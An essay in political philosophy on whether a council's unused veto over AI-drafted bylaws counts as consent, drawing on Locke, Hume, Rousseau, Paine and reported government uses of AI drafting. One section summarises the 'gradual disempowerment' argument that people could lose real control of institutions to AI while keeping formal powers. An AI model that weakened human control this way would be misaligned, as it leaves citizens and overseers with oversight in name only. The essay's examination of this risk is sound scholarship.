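# Whether an unused veto amounts to consent and makes outcomes legitimate

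## The unused veto and the argument that it is consent

A veto is the power to block a proposal, but not to write or amend it. A president who can reject a bill but not change it has a veto, and so does a co-owner who must sign before a house can be sold. Many vetoes go unused for years, and people who like the results tend to say that whoever held the veto must have agreed, since they could have refused and didn't. The idea is an old one in political philosophy. John Locke held that people can tacitly agree to a government by living under it, and David Hume replied that most of them have no real choice. Governments now also use the argument when they adopt AI systems to draft laws and regulations, pointing out that people still have the last word.

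The holder is the person or body that has the veto. The drafter is whoever writes the proposals that the holder may block, here often an AI system. The fallback is what happens if the holder uses the veto. Usually the existing state of affairs continues, but the fallback can be much worse than that. A parliament that votes down a budget may get last year's budget again, or a government that cannot pay its staff. A member who would willingly risk keeping last year's budget might accept almost any new one to avoid leaving staff unpaid.

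Suppose a town has handed the drafting of its bylaws to an AI system. The system produces 400 drafts a year, each 40 pages long. A draft takes effect after 30 days unless the town's nine-member council strikes it out. The council cannot amend or replace a draft, and if it strikes one out, the old bylaws stay in force. On an average day about 33 drafts are still open to veto, and a council member who wanted to read every draft would have to read about 44 pages a day, including weekends. In five years the system has produced 2,000 drafts and the council has struck out none. The town then fines a resident under one of these bylaws, and the resident asks who agreed to it. The town clerk answers that the council did, because it could have struck the bylaw out and didn't.

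### Consent and the things that resemble it

Consent is an act that gives another person a right or permission they would otherwise lack. A patient's consent, for example, makes an operation treatment rather than assault. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), the philosopher A. John Simmons divides actual consent into express and tacit consent. People give express consent in words or by a direct gesture such as a raised hand, and tacit consent by silence or inaction when the choice is clear and nobody is forcing it. Tacit consent is still real consent, because the person has made a choice by keeping quiet.

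Several other things look like consent and are easy to confuse with it. Suppose Ana's neighbour wants to park a van in her driveway.

- Tacit consent: he tells her he will start on Monday unless she objects, and Ana, who has understood him and means to let him, says nothing.
- Approval, which is an attitude and needs no act: Ana thinks a van puts off burglars and is glad to see it there, though nobody asked her and she has told nobody.
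- Acquiescence, which is going along with something for whatever reason, without necessarily authorising it: Ana resents the van and keeps quiet because she cannot face a quarrel.
- Hypothetical consent, the consent a person would give if asked, which nobody has in fact given: Ana is abroad and out of reach, and would have said yes.
- Ratification, approval that comes after the fact and makes an act count as one's own: the neighbour orders gravel for the drive in Ana's name without her authority, and when she finds out she accepts the order as hers.

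Approval and consent can each occur without the other. Ana can be pleased about a van she never permitted, and a patient can dread an operation and still sign the form. Acquiescence is harder to distinguish from tacit consent, because in both cases an observer sees only that a woman says nothing about a van. Likewise, the council's record would show zero vetoes in 2,000 drafts whether the council had read every page and was content to let each draft through or had opened none of them.

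Simmons accepts an appeal to hypothetical consent when it concerns what someone would have agreed to if able, as when doctors treat an injured person who is unconscious. He regards appeals to what a fully rational person would accept, or to what real people would have accepted under pressure to answer, as arguments that the arrangement is a good one, which don't depend on consent. Someone who defends the town by saying that any sensible council would have let these bylaws pass is making this second kind of argument, which concerns the merits of the bylaws and not what the council did.

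Even an explicit yes is not always binding. According to Simmons, the person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent, act voluntarily, and agree to something that consent can make acceptable. The last condition rules out selling oneself into slavery.

### Legitimacy and belief in it

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that others ought to accept. It differs from the power to enforce decisions, which a protection racket also has. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief, which may be mistaken, that a decision-maker has this right. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean only the belief, which he traced to tradition, faith in a leader, or trust in legality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this with the normative concept, which concerns whether the power or authority is in fact justified. It describes one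 widely held view that a state has *de facto* authority if it claims the right to rule and enough people acquiesce, but that this authority is legitimate only if the state actually has that right.

If the town's residents pay their fines without complaint because the bylaws came through the official channel, they show the belief in legitimacy that Weber described, and the town has effective rule. That leaves open whether the town has the right to fine them. Whether the bylaws are just may not settle the question either. John Rawls thought that institutions could be legitimate and still unjust, and Philip Pettit holds that a state can be illegitimate because it imposes a perfectly just order in the wrong way.

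### The argument

The clerk's answer to the resident, written out in full, has four premises.

1. The holder was free to refuse.
2. The holder did not refuse.
3. Not refusing, when free to refuse, is consenting.
4. Consent makes the outcome legitimate.

If all four are true, the outcome is legitimate. The logic is sound enough that a critic has to find a premise to reject.

The argument has considerable merit, because people often consent to things they could not have written and cannot change. Patients consent to operations they did not design, and passengers accept airline terms they cannot renegotiate. The lack of a drafting power therefore does not by itself defeat the clerk's argument. The council is also much better placed to consent by silence than a citizen who merely lives somewhere, because it has a definite legal power, a known date by which to use it, and nobody threatening it.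 If silence ever counts as consent in public life, it plausibly does in a case like this one.

But the argument depends heavily on what "free" means. In a thin sense, the council is free if no rule or threat stops it from striking out a draft. Premise 1 is then obviously true of the town, but premise 3 becomes hard to believe, because it implies that the council consents to drafts it has never opened. In a thicker sense, a veto holder is free only if it also understands the proposal, has time to weigh it and can tolerate the fallback. This makes premise 3 much more plausible, but premise 1 becomes a factual claim about nine people and 16,000 pages a year, and it would need evidence. The argument fails if it uses the thin sense in premise 1 and the thick sense in premise 3, and the clerk's quick answer makes that mistake easy.

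Even if the council consented, the person fined is a resident, and the residents had no veto. Simmons finds personal consent by far the most convincing kind, since a majority's authority over someone seems to depend on that person's own earlier consent to majority rule. The clerk therefore needs to explain how the council's consent extends to the residents. Elections are the obvious explanation, but it would have to cover bylaws on which no councillor ever voted.

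Premise 1 is covered in the parts on dependence and on the holder's ability to judge. The part on the holder's wishes covers how much the bare fact in premise 2 can show. Premise 3 is covered in the parts on Locke and Hume, on a sovereign people that leaves a law standing, on the conditions for silent consent, and on silence in law. Premise 4 is covered in the part on legitimacy with and without consent.

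### Formal powers and real influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for worrying about powers that remain only in name. It argues that people could lose control of the institutions they live under without a coup, and without any AI system seeking power. On its account, economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on people. A state that relies on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them reasonably content, and soldiers and officials can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen it absent. The closest example of its absence is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income and tends to answer less to its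 citizens.

If AI takes over the work, people are needed less, and the deliberate controls weaken too. Competition drives this process, since a state or firm that keeps humans in every role falls behind one that doesn't. Losses in one area also spread to others, for example when companies that profit from automation use the money to influence policy. In lawmaking, Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is.

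This forecast is based on incentives and historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of these systems have no outside reference point for measuring how far they serve people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms behind gradual scenarios and identifies an assumption they share, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power little by little. But the forecast matters here even if it comes true only in part. If a body can have a formal power without actual influence, then the council's veto supports premise 1 only in the thin sense.

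People can also lose influence over a decision well before the final step. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a pseudonymous developer of AI tools for government who has to follow legal advice that decision-making must not pass to AI, doubts that this rule is as clear as it sounds, because earlier steps fix the scope of the final decision. One such step is sorting public responses to a consultation. Britain's tool for this, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses on water reform into themes in about two hours, followed by 22 hours of expert checks, according to the government's account in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A different set of themes might have made different policies look reasonable to the minister. But benjosaur admits that human sorters would also disagree among themselves, so a changed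 outcome doesn't prove that anybody lost control.

### Governments that draft with AI

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious official plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a system that will link all federal and local laws to court rulings and public services and regularly suggest updates to the laws. The government expects it to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. The following month an official notice, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025), made human legislators responsible for approving and issuing regulations, with AI as a supporting tool. The system is not yet in service. In November 2026 the cabinet's secretary general said it would be released in 2027 and described software that finds gaps in the law and proposes drafts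 for specialists to review, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026).

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the U.S. Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and that "good enough" would do. At a demonstration for staff, the presenter put Gemini's share of the work at 80 to 90 percent. One employee came away thinking that staff would be proofreaders. The department had by then lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

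The nearest real match to the invented town is Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) draws on 1,974 ChatGPT sessions that the city manager released after a public records request. In December 2025 he gave the chatbot another county's proposed rules on data centers and asked for a Kingsland version, which it produced in under a minute. Within three months the council passed the ordinance 3-0. Before the vote, one member praised the work and said they did not know who had written it. The council later rescinded the ordinance, which included a zoning district that the city reportedly does not have, according to Downing (2026), in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

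None of these laws or rules takes effect simply because nobody objected. The Emirati plan calls for legislators to approve each regulation, the American department sends its drafts on for further review, and Kingsland's council voted yes. In the invented town, a draft takes effect without that last affirmative act. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the Kingsland council knew so little about the text, but a recorded vote is still something a member did. People also sometimes use the checks they have. A person who has advised the office of lawyers for the US House of Representatives told Politico that the lawyers spend more time repairing AI-written bills than they would need to draft them from scratch (reported in Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*).

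Legislators have never written all their own laws. Staff and lobbyists also draft them, and lobbyists' text sometimes passes almost unchanged, as legal experts point out in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Those laws have been the legislature's own because it voted for them. Maggy Krell, a California assembly member, wants a constitutional amendment that would invalidate any law if AI replaced human decision-making in producing it. She would still let lawmakers use AI for research, but she has not explained how anyone would tell the two uses apart. A court applying her rule to the invented town would have to decide whether nine people who could have vetoed a draft made a decision by letting the 30 days pass.

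## Tacit consent in Locke and Hume's objections to it

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke holds that everyone is naturally free and that nobody can come under another person's political power without their own consent. Nobody can consent for anyone else, so a father who promises to obey a government binds only himself, and his son, once grown, is as free as the father was. This account fits the founders of a state, who agree to join it. But almost everyone else grows up in an existing state and never says whether they agree to join, so Locke has to address whether people can make a decision by letting time pass. He thinks these people consent too, and that the consent goes unnoticed because each person gives it separately on coming of age.

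### Locke on land, lodgings and highways

In sections 119 to 122 Locke asks what should count as tacit consent, and how far it binds a person who has said nothing. On the first question, he holds that anyone who possesses or enjoys any part of a government's territory thereby consents to its laws, whether they own an estate, take a room for a week or just travel freely on the highway. He adds that, in effect, being in the territory is enough.

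Locke starts from the claim that the founders of a state put their land under its jurisdiction permanently, and that whoever later buys or inherits any of it takes it on the same terms. Russell (1986), in *Locke on Express and Tacit Consent*, therefore treats landownership as Locke's central case. Russell also finds Locke inconsistent about heirs. In one passage a son who inherits land must become a full member of the society, but in another he need only consent tacitly.

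Locke is more cautious on the second question. The obligation "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so a landowner who has consented only tacitly can sell his land, leave, and join another state or help to start one. Someone who has consented expressly normally remains a subject for life. Tacit consent also does not make anyone a member of the society. A foreigner who lives quietly in a country until he dies must obey its laws, but he is no more a member of it than a long-staying guest is a member of the family.

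The town clerk could use this argument to claim that the fined resident consented to the town's bylaws by living there and walking on its pavements. But the argument makes the council's veto irrelevant, because it would work just as well in a town with no council.

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin had a related worry about Locke. If everyone consents automatically, consent seems to make no difference, and she concluded that on his theory people really owe obedience because the government is a good one. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, replies that consent can be necessary without being sufficient. He imagines making a friend two promises, one to help him commit a murder and one to give him half a year's income. Only the second binds, but it binds because he made it, not because giving money away is permissible. Similarly, the council's consent might give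 a decent bylaw its authority, even if no consent could give authority to a monstrous one.

Simmons thinks Locke went wrong by confusing signs of consent with acts that merely "imply consent". A sign of consent expresses an intention to consent. An act can imply consent without expressing any such intention, in one of these ways:

- It shows that the person would have agreed if asked.
- It would be pointless unless the person were ready to agree.
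- It puts the person under the same duty that consent would have created. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's calls without ever having agreed to.

Locke's traveller is like the baseball player. If using the highway creates a duty to obey, the duty comes from fairness or gratitude, and calling it consent only hides its source. The clerk's phrase "must have agreed" has the same ambiguity. If a council praised the drafting system at every meeting, its praise would be good evidence only that it would have agreed to most drafts if asked.

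Samuel Pufendorf, a German jurist whose work Locke used and admired, had a stricter rule than Locke's. He allowed that people can consent without words, but only where circumstances "on every side conspire to ground the presumption". Otherwise, as Russell quotes him, a mere hint of agreement could put a man under an obligation. The town meets this rule in part. Its deadline is public and everyone knows the legal effect of silence, but the volume of drafts could also explain why nobody objected.

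### Prerogative and the people who let it pass

The council is less like the highway traveller than like the people in Locke's chapter on prerogative. Prerogative is a ruler's power to act at discretion for the public good where the law gives no direction, and sometimes against the law. For example, Locke says a ruler may need to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, even though strict law would forbid it. He thinks rulers need this power because a legislature is not always in session and is usually too large and slow to act in time.

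In section 164 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke traces prerogative to the people's "permitting their rulers to do several things, of their own free choice", and to their acquiescing afterwards. This is close to the town's arrangement, because in both cases someone else takes the initiative and the people could limit it but don't. Locke thinks their silence does permit something, which most of his critics would not grant, but the permission he describes is narrower than the clerk needs.

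This permission covers only action for the public good. If a ruler uses prerogative for a separate interest, the people have reason to limit it by law, and doing so takes away nothing that was ever his. The permission also doesn't grow with use. Locke repeats an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors treat as precedent what the people had allowed out of trust. On this view, 2,000 unopposed drafts create no right to have the next one go unopposed. If the town replaces its drafting system with a newer model, the permission doesn't carry over to the new model either.

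Locke describes the acquiescing people in two different ways. He says the English watched the whole tendency of their best princes' actions and were satisfied, but elsewhere he says that people are "far from examining" prerogative as long as its use is tolerable. A council could fit either description. Nine members who sample some drafts each month and like how the town is run may well permit the general practice without having read most of the bylaws. If they never look at the drafts, it is harder to see what they have permitted. Locke himself suggests that early peoples put no limits on their kings partly because they had never experienced tyranny. If so, we can learn little from their silence about how good the kings were.

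Locke limits prerogative partly by reasoning that a rational creature cannot be supposed to submit to another for its own harm. This claim is about what sensible people would accept, so it is close to hypothetical consent rather than actual consent, and it would restrain a ruler whatever the people had allowed.

The council's silence is in one respect better evidence of consent than the silence Locke had in mind. Locke holds that when a ruler and a people disagree about prerogative, no judge on earth can decide between them, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resistance. He expects them to resist only when the majority feel the harm and are weary of it, so they may stay silent under a good deal of bad government. A council needs only a vote to strike out a bylaw, so it can object to much smaller things.

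### Hume's cases

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume accepts that consent can justify a government, and calls it the best and most sacred foundation where it exists. But he argues that it has hardly ever existed, since almost every government began in conquest or usurpation. He also offers a series of cases against tacit consent, some of which apply to a veto holder much more than others do.

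Hume first argues that staying in a country can express consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on their choice. He says people born under an established government believe instead that they owe allegiance by birth, much as they owe respect to their parents. He therefore finds it absurd to infer a choice that they would themselves disclaim.

This objection is much weaker against the council, whose members know that they have a veto and when it expires. But a new councillor who hears from her colleagues that nobody ever strikes out a draft may come to see the 30 days as a waiting period and not believe that she can really veto anything. This would be an easy mistake after five years without a veto, so a long silence can weaken the belief that is needed for silence to count as consent. Hume also describes subjects who willingly accept a prince because they think he already has a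 title to rule. Similarly, a councillor who lets a draft through because she regards whatever the system writes as already the town's law believes she is recognising an existing authority, not conferring it.

The poor peasant faces a different obstacle. He may know that the law lets him leave, but the right is of almost no use to him because he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. A councillor can usually veto without much hardship as long as the old bylaws still work. It is hard to say how much hardship a refusal must bring before silence no longer counts as consent, and the question would be pressing for a town that can no longer write its own bylaws.

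In Hume's best-known case, someone carries a sleeping man aboard a ship, and when he wakes he can obey the master or jump into the ocean and die. Hume denies that the man freely consents to the master's rule by staying aboard. Adam Smith used the same example in lectures from about 1763, which Mises Wire quotes. In Smith's version, the man learns only at sea that being aboard counts as a contract to obey.

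It is less obvious why Hume's ship example counts against tacit consent. *Hume on Consent* (2024), a Pomona College class handout, contrasts it with a passage from his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*. There Hume writes that a badly wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon must keep his promise, although force is not essentially different from other motives of hope or fear. If so, desperate need does not by itself cancel an obligation. But the wounded man made a promise in words, while the man on the ship only failed to jump. He would have stayed aboard whether he admired the master or hated him, so staying does not express consent. This seems a better explanation of the example than that desperation cancels his consent, and even someone who thinks the wounded man must pay can accept it.

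The council's silence is much better evidence of consent to single bylaws than of consent to being governed by this drafter. The council can reject one draft and carry on as before, whereas the passenger in Hume's example can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea. But it has no comparably easy way to refuse the drafting system as a whole. It could reject all 400 drafts a year, but it could not write replacements, and the town would have to live with bylaws that nobody could update. Councillors elected after the town adopted the system also had no part in that choice, although they did choose to stand for office, while Hume's passenger was carried aboard asleep.

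Hume next supposes that a prince bans emigration, as the ancient Muscovites did on pain of death. He thinks the ban would be reasonable if emigration threatened to empty the country, and he doubts that it would release everyone from allegiance. Yet it takes away the choice that was meant to produce the allegiance. The same test applies to the town. Suppose it abolished the veto, and residents and courts treated new bylaws exactly as before. That would suggest that they had never thought the bylaws got their authority from the veto. They could be wrong, though Hume held that general opinion is the only standard in moral questions.

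Hume's usurper is a harder case for anyone who infers consent from a lack of objections. He has banished the lawful prince, and his troops are so well disciplined that for ten or a dozen years nobody rebels or even murmurs, though the people hate him throughout. They greet the old prince with joy when he returns, yet the tacit consent that one might infer from their living under him is "no more than what they formerly gave to the tyrant". Their outward conduct is the same under a ruler they hate as under one to whom they are loyal.

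Hume gives another reason for silence that doesn't depend on many troops, so it could apply to the council, which faces none. A usurper's followers may all want him to fall but still obey him because none of them knows what the others want. Similarly, each of the nine councillors might dislike a draft but assume that the other eight are content with it. The councillors can find out by talking, which Hume's usurper takes care to prevent, so the problem is much smaller for them than for a nation. It is still a reason to ask whether the council ever discusses the drafts.

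The last case is the Revolution of 1688 and its settlement, in which Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. Hume points out that the majority of seven hundred people decided this for nearly ten million. He does not doubt that most of the ten million acquiesced willingly, but they had no choice in the matter, and the new government punished those who refused to submit.

The councillors correspond to the seven hundred, so this case doesn't challenge the claim that they consented. It does count against the clerk's reply to the resident, who corresponds to one of the ten million. The resident may have been happy with the town's bylaws until the fine arrived and still have authorised none of them. The comparison makes the council look better than it should, because the seven hundred actually voted.

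Hume does allow one good example of tacit consent, a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its prince, government and laws. He calls this the truest consent of this kind. A councillor who runs for office knowing how the veto works is much like that foreigner, because she knowingly accepts the procedure. But the foreigner also knows the laws, while she cannot know drafts that the system has yet to write.

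Some contract theorists, including Dietrich (2014) in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority*, argue that Hume's cases show only that existing states fail the test of consent, not that the test is wrong. Dietrich thinks a state can easily fix the problem of belief by formally asking its citizens for consent, or by telling them that it will take their staying as approval. The lack of alternatives is harder to fix, because that would take a right to emigrate, a right to secede, and some place for people who want no state at all. The town's 30-day rule already does what Dietrich's simple remedy requires, at least for the council.

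Dietrich also considers a socialist who stays in a capitalist state because nobody else wants to found a socialist one. He thinks the man consents, because the option he lacks would require forcing other people to join him. This argument does not apply to a councillor who lets a mediocre draft through because she cannot amend it, since the town could have given her the power to amend it without violating anyone's rights. She may still have consented, as people do to many take-it-or-leave-it offers, but the clerk would need another argument to show it.

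### The modern defence of residence

Most political philosophers have given up the view that people consent to a state by living in it, largely because of Simmons's criticisms. But Harry Beran, Bernard Boxill and Michael Otsuka have each defended some form of it, and Michael Davis has offered a lawyer's reading of Locke on which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, responds to the usual objections that residents don't intend to consent, don't know that they are consenting, and don't stay freely.

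Puryear argues that a person can consent without intending to. He describes a port terminal in Barbados where a sign declares that entering counts as consent to a search. He read the sign and went in because he wanted to see the city. He didn't intend to consent to anything, but he thinks he plainly did. He goes further with consent by inaction, arguing that even the inaction can be unintended. In his example, a host announces that any guest who stays past ten o'clock agrees to have a cleaning charge put on their credit card. One guest hears this, gets caught up in conversation and is still there at half past ten. Puryear holds that the host may charge the card, even though the guest never meant to stay.

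Knowledge is more difficult, because residents have seen no sign. Beran argues that educated adults know these things:

1. By remaining in a state when they come of age, they accept full membership of it.
2. Anyone who freely joins an association with rules takes on a duty to obey them.
3. A state is such an association.

It follows that they have a duty to obey, and Beran thinks adults who don't draw this conclusion may be negligent. Simmons doubts that ordinary people believe the first claim, since they don't treat coming of age as joining anything. Puryear concedes that they may not but argues that they ought to, because people understand that they submit to another country's authority when they travel there, and so should see that they submit to their own by staying.

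This step looks weak. A traveller who knows that foreign police will not accept ignorance as an excuse knows something about enforcement, but she could still think that the foreign government had no right to rule anybody. Puryear needs her to know that staying grants a right, and her caution doesn't show that she knows this.

Puryear borrows another example from Locke to argue that people can stay somewhere voluntarily even if they cannot leave. A man wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see, and he is glad to stay. Puryear thinks most Americans are like this man, and guesses that fewer than ten percent remain only because they have no way out. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that people without an exit can never act freely. But Puryear notes that wanting to live somewhere is different from accepting the state's authority. It would be odd to conclude that the man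 had agreed to the rules of the house because he enjoyed the company.

Simmons replies that even if a state held a formal ceremony at which every young adult chose to stay or go, and paid the fares of the poor, anyone who went would have to leave home, family and friends behind. Joseph Tussman, who defends such a ceremony, answers that an unpleasant alternative does not make a choice involuntary. Simmons asks whether a prisoner who has a knife, and could wound himself badly enough to be moved to a hospital, freely chooses to stay in prison if he doesn't.

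Beran has a better answer than Tussman's. A patient who will die without treatment must promise to follow the hospital's rules to get it, and the promise binds him although he had no real alternative. Klosko (1991), in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, accepts the example but denies that it helps the state, because the hospital did not make the patient ill. If the hospital's own agent had infected him to get his promise, the promise would be void. A state that tells its citizens to consent or leave creates their predicament, so it is closer to the hospital that infected its patient.

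Klosko's condition is a useful test for vetoes because it depends on who made the fallback bad. The town's old bylaws predate the drafting system, so a council that strikes out a draft returns to rules the drafter had no part in making. The result would change if the people who installed the system had first repealed the old bylaws so that the council would never dare to refuse a new one.

Klosko's second objection is to the political theorist Michael Walzer's suggestion that citizens who decline to consent could live as "resident aliens at home", without a vote and with fewer military duties. They would still have to obey the law and pay taxes. But if people who have expressly refused consent still owe these things, their duty must come from something other than consent. The same applies to the fine, since hardly anyone thinks the resident could have escaped it by writing to the town in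 advance to withhold consent.

Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, tries to repair the theory of tacit consent by improving the alternatives to consenting. He would give everyone the chance to acquire a fair plot of land outside any state's jurisdiction, so that anyone who refused to consent could withdraw there instead of leaping into the ocean, as in Hume's ship example. He admits this is not enough, because for many people no amount of land would make a solitary life nearly as good as life in society. They would also need a wide range of societies to choose from and the means to move between them. Only then could one infer that they stay because the place suits them, and not out of resignation "in the face of a paucity of choice".

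Bertram (2003), in *Libertarianism without inequality (5)*, observes that no actual state offers these exits, so on this account none would seem to have authority over its citizens. Otsuka replied in the comments that actual states systematically violate the right not to be ruled without consent, though people shouldn't all stop obeying at once, since the anarchy would be worse. Beran and Boxill also think that existing states need reform before they can claim this kind of consent. Only Puryear defends the view that residence in states as they are counts as consent. Bertram also mentions that many people would call a theocracy with a torture chamber illegitimate even if its subjects could leave. Otsuka, by contrast, accepts that free and equal consent can legitimise very illiberal societies.

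The residence theory probably fails for ordinary residents, mostly because they lack the knowledge that consent requires. The council can avoid this problem because it has something very like the sign in Barbados. Puryear's party guest is the clerk's best analogy, since the rule was announced, there was a deadline, and the guest let it pass without thinking. If the guest consented, councillors can consent to a draft without forming an intention about it. But the guest knew roughly what staying would commit them to. Puryear requires a person to know, at least in general terms, what they are agreeing to, or to have no good excuse for not knowing, and a councillor facing 44 pages a day may have a good excuse.

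## When a sovereign people leaves a law standing

Locke's traveller and Hume's passenger have no legal power to stop the rules they live under. The council does, which makes it more like a sovereign that could repeal a law at any time but leaves it in place. Several writers from Hobbes onward have asked what such silence means, mostly because people obey laws whose makers are dead and customs that nobody enacted, and it isn't obvious whose will these rules express.

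### Hobbes on the silent sovereign

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), defines law as the command of the sovereign, the person or assembly that holds supreme power in a state. Customs are hard to fit into this definition because people treat them as law although no sovereign commanded them. Hobbes answers that a custom gets its authority from the sovereign's will, "signified by his silence", and not from its age. He applies the same reasoning to a conqueror who lets a defeated people keep their old laws. Those laws become the conqueror's, because for Hobbes the legislator is whoever's authority keeps a law in force, regardless of who first made it.

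The town's bylaws resemble customs in that the council never voted for any of them. But Hobbes claims less for silence than the clerk does. He writes only that it is "sometimes an argument of Consent", where "argument" means a sign or evidence. Later in the same chapter, he allows that a judge's wrong decision can become new law if the sovereign knows of it and lets it stand. He doesn't repeat this condition for customs, but it is hard to see how a sovereign could signify anything about a practice he had never heard of.

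Hobbes also doesn't think that a sovereign's silence gains force over time. A custom is law only as long as the sovereign stays silent about it, and he loses no rights by tolerating it for a long time, since many injustices go unchecked for longer than anyone can remember. Locke holds much the same view of prerogative.

### Rousseau's two safeguards

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau defines the sovereign as the whole body of citizens. Their laws express the general will, which aims at the common good, and the government only carries the laws out. But Rousseau allows that rulers' commands can pass for the general will if the sovereign is free to oppose them and does not, because he takes universal silence to imply the people's consent. This is very nearly the clerk's argument, including the premise about freedom to refuse.

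Rousseau later extends the idea to old laws. He argues that a law does not bind today merely because it was passed yesterday, but that the sovereign continually confirms any law it could abolish and doesn't. He thinks this explains why people respect old laws. If the sovereign had not found them good all along, he says, it would have revoked them a thousand times.

Rousseau puts two limits on this. The first is that the sovereign cannot consent in advance. It can say that it now wills what a certain man wills, but not that it will also want whatever he wants tomorrow. A people that promises simply to obey "dissolves itself", because it no longer has a will of its own. If the councillors had agreed in the first year never to strike out a draft, their later silences would only carry out that promise, which on Rousseau's view was worthless. A council that forms a view of each draft as it arrives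 does not have this problem.

The other limit is a regular vote. Rousseau worries about rulers who ban meetings in the name of public order and then claim the support of everyone who is too frightened to speak. His example is the decemvirs, a board of ten magistrates in early Rome, who tried to stay in power by forbidding the people's assemblies to meet. He therefore wants assemblies to meet on fixed dates, without needing a summons, and he wants the government to have no lawful way to cancel them. Each assembly would open with separate votes on whether to keep the present form of government and whether to leave it in the hands of the people now running it.

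The town could easily copy this. Each year the council would vote first on whether to keep the drafting system at all, and then on whether to keep the current AI system. Two votes a year are a small burden compared with 16,000 pages. A yes vote would be express consent to the arrangement, but it would not show that the council had agreed to the bylaw under which the town fined the resident.

Flora Champy (2020), in *The Silent Expression of the General Will*, reads Rousseau as holding that the people's stillness always means something, because nobody can silence them completely. That may be right, but the stillness need not mean consent. Rousseau says that under a bad government nobody takes a step to attend the assembly, partly because people expect that the general will won't prevail. Their absence then indicates something closer to despair. The same could be true of councillors who have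 stopped coming to meetings because they believe the drafts will pass anyway.

Rousseau also declares that any law the people have not ratified in person is void, which seems to contradict what he says in favour of silence. The two claims could be reconciled if silence can keep in force a law that the assembly once passed, and can let a ruler's particular orders stand, but cannot make a new general law. If this reading is correct, Rousseau is of little use to the clerk, because the 2,000 bylaws are general rules that no assembly ever passed.

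Rousseau would also not accept the council's silence as the residents' consent. He regards elected deputies as stewards who cannot make final decisions, and says the English are free only while they are electing members of parliament. James Miller's essay *Consent* describes how Madison and the French philosopher Condorcet accepted a compromise for countries too large for annual assemblies, in which voters renew their consent by electing the people who legislate for them. The clerk's appeal to elections relies on that compromise.

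### Paine on laws that nobody repeals

Thomas Paine wrote *Rights of Man* (1791) in answer to Edmund Burke, a critic of the French Revolution. Burke had cited a declaration in which Parliament submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine replied that no generation has the right to bind the ones that follow, so he had to explain why old laws still bind anyone. He argued that they draw their force from the consent of the living, who keep a law in force by not repealing it. In his words, "the non-repealing passes for consent".

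For Paine, people's failure to repeal a law counts as consent only if they are able to repeal it. A clause that claims to hold for ever, he says, by its nature cannot have the consent of the living.

This condition is a problem for the clerk, because a veto is not a power of repeal. The council has 30 days to veto a draft, and after that it cannot use its veto against the bylaw. Whatever its silence meant during those 30 days, the council cannot have continued to consent afterwards in Paine's sense. A councillor who took office in the third year has never been able to veto anything from the first two. If the resident broke a bylaw from the first year, perhaps no current councillor ever had a chance to block it. The town could fix this by giving the council a power of repeal, but for now the clerk can appeal only to what an earlier council did or failed to do.

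George H. Smith, a libertarian writer on the history of ideas, calls tacit consent a "standard escape hatch" for social contract theories that start from individual rights. The description seems fair to Paine. He needs the consent of living people, but his evidence for it is that Parliament did not repeal the law. An individual cannot repeal a law, and most people in England in 1791 could not even vote for the members of Parliament who could.

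Five years earlier, Paine had also given a good reason to doubt his own rule. In *Dissertations on Government* (1786), a defence of a Philadelphia bank's charter, he proposed that all laws should lapse after thirty years, roughly the time from coming of age to a natural death. Legislators would re-enact the good laws and let the rest go. Britain had no such rule, and Paine complained that many obsolete and forgotten laws were still in force there, and that somebody occasionally revived one to trap the unwary. It is hard to see how people consent to a law they have forgotten. Paine's example also counts against Rousseau's view that old laws must have survived because they were excellent.

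### Jefferson's case for expiry dates

Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, proposed a similar limit in a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789. He argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning they may use it and enjoy what it produces but may not burden it for those who come after. He concluded that debts, constitutions and laws should last only as long as the generation that made them.

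To find out how long that is, Jefferson uses a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon. He imagines a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. It always has 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 are over 21. Half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which Jefferson rounds up to 19 years. After that, most of the adults who were alive when a law passed are dead, so in his view the law expires and enforcing it any longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

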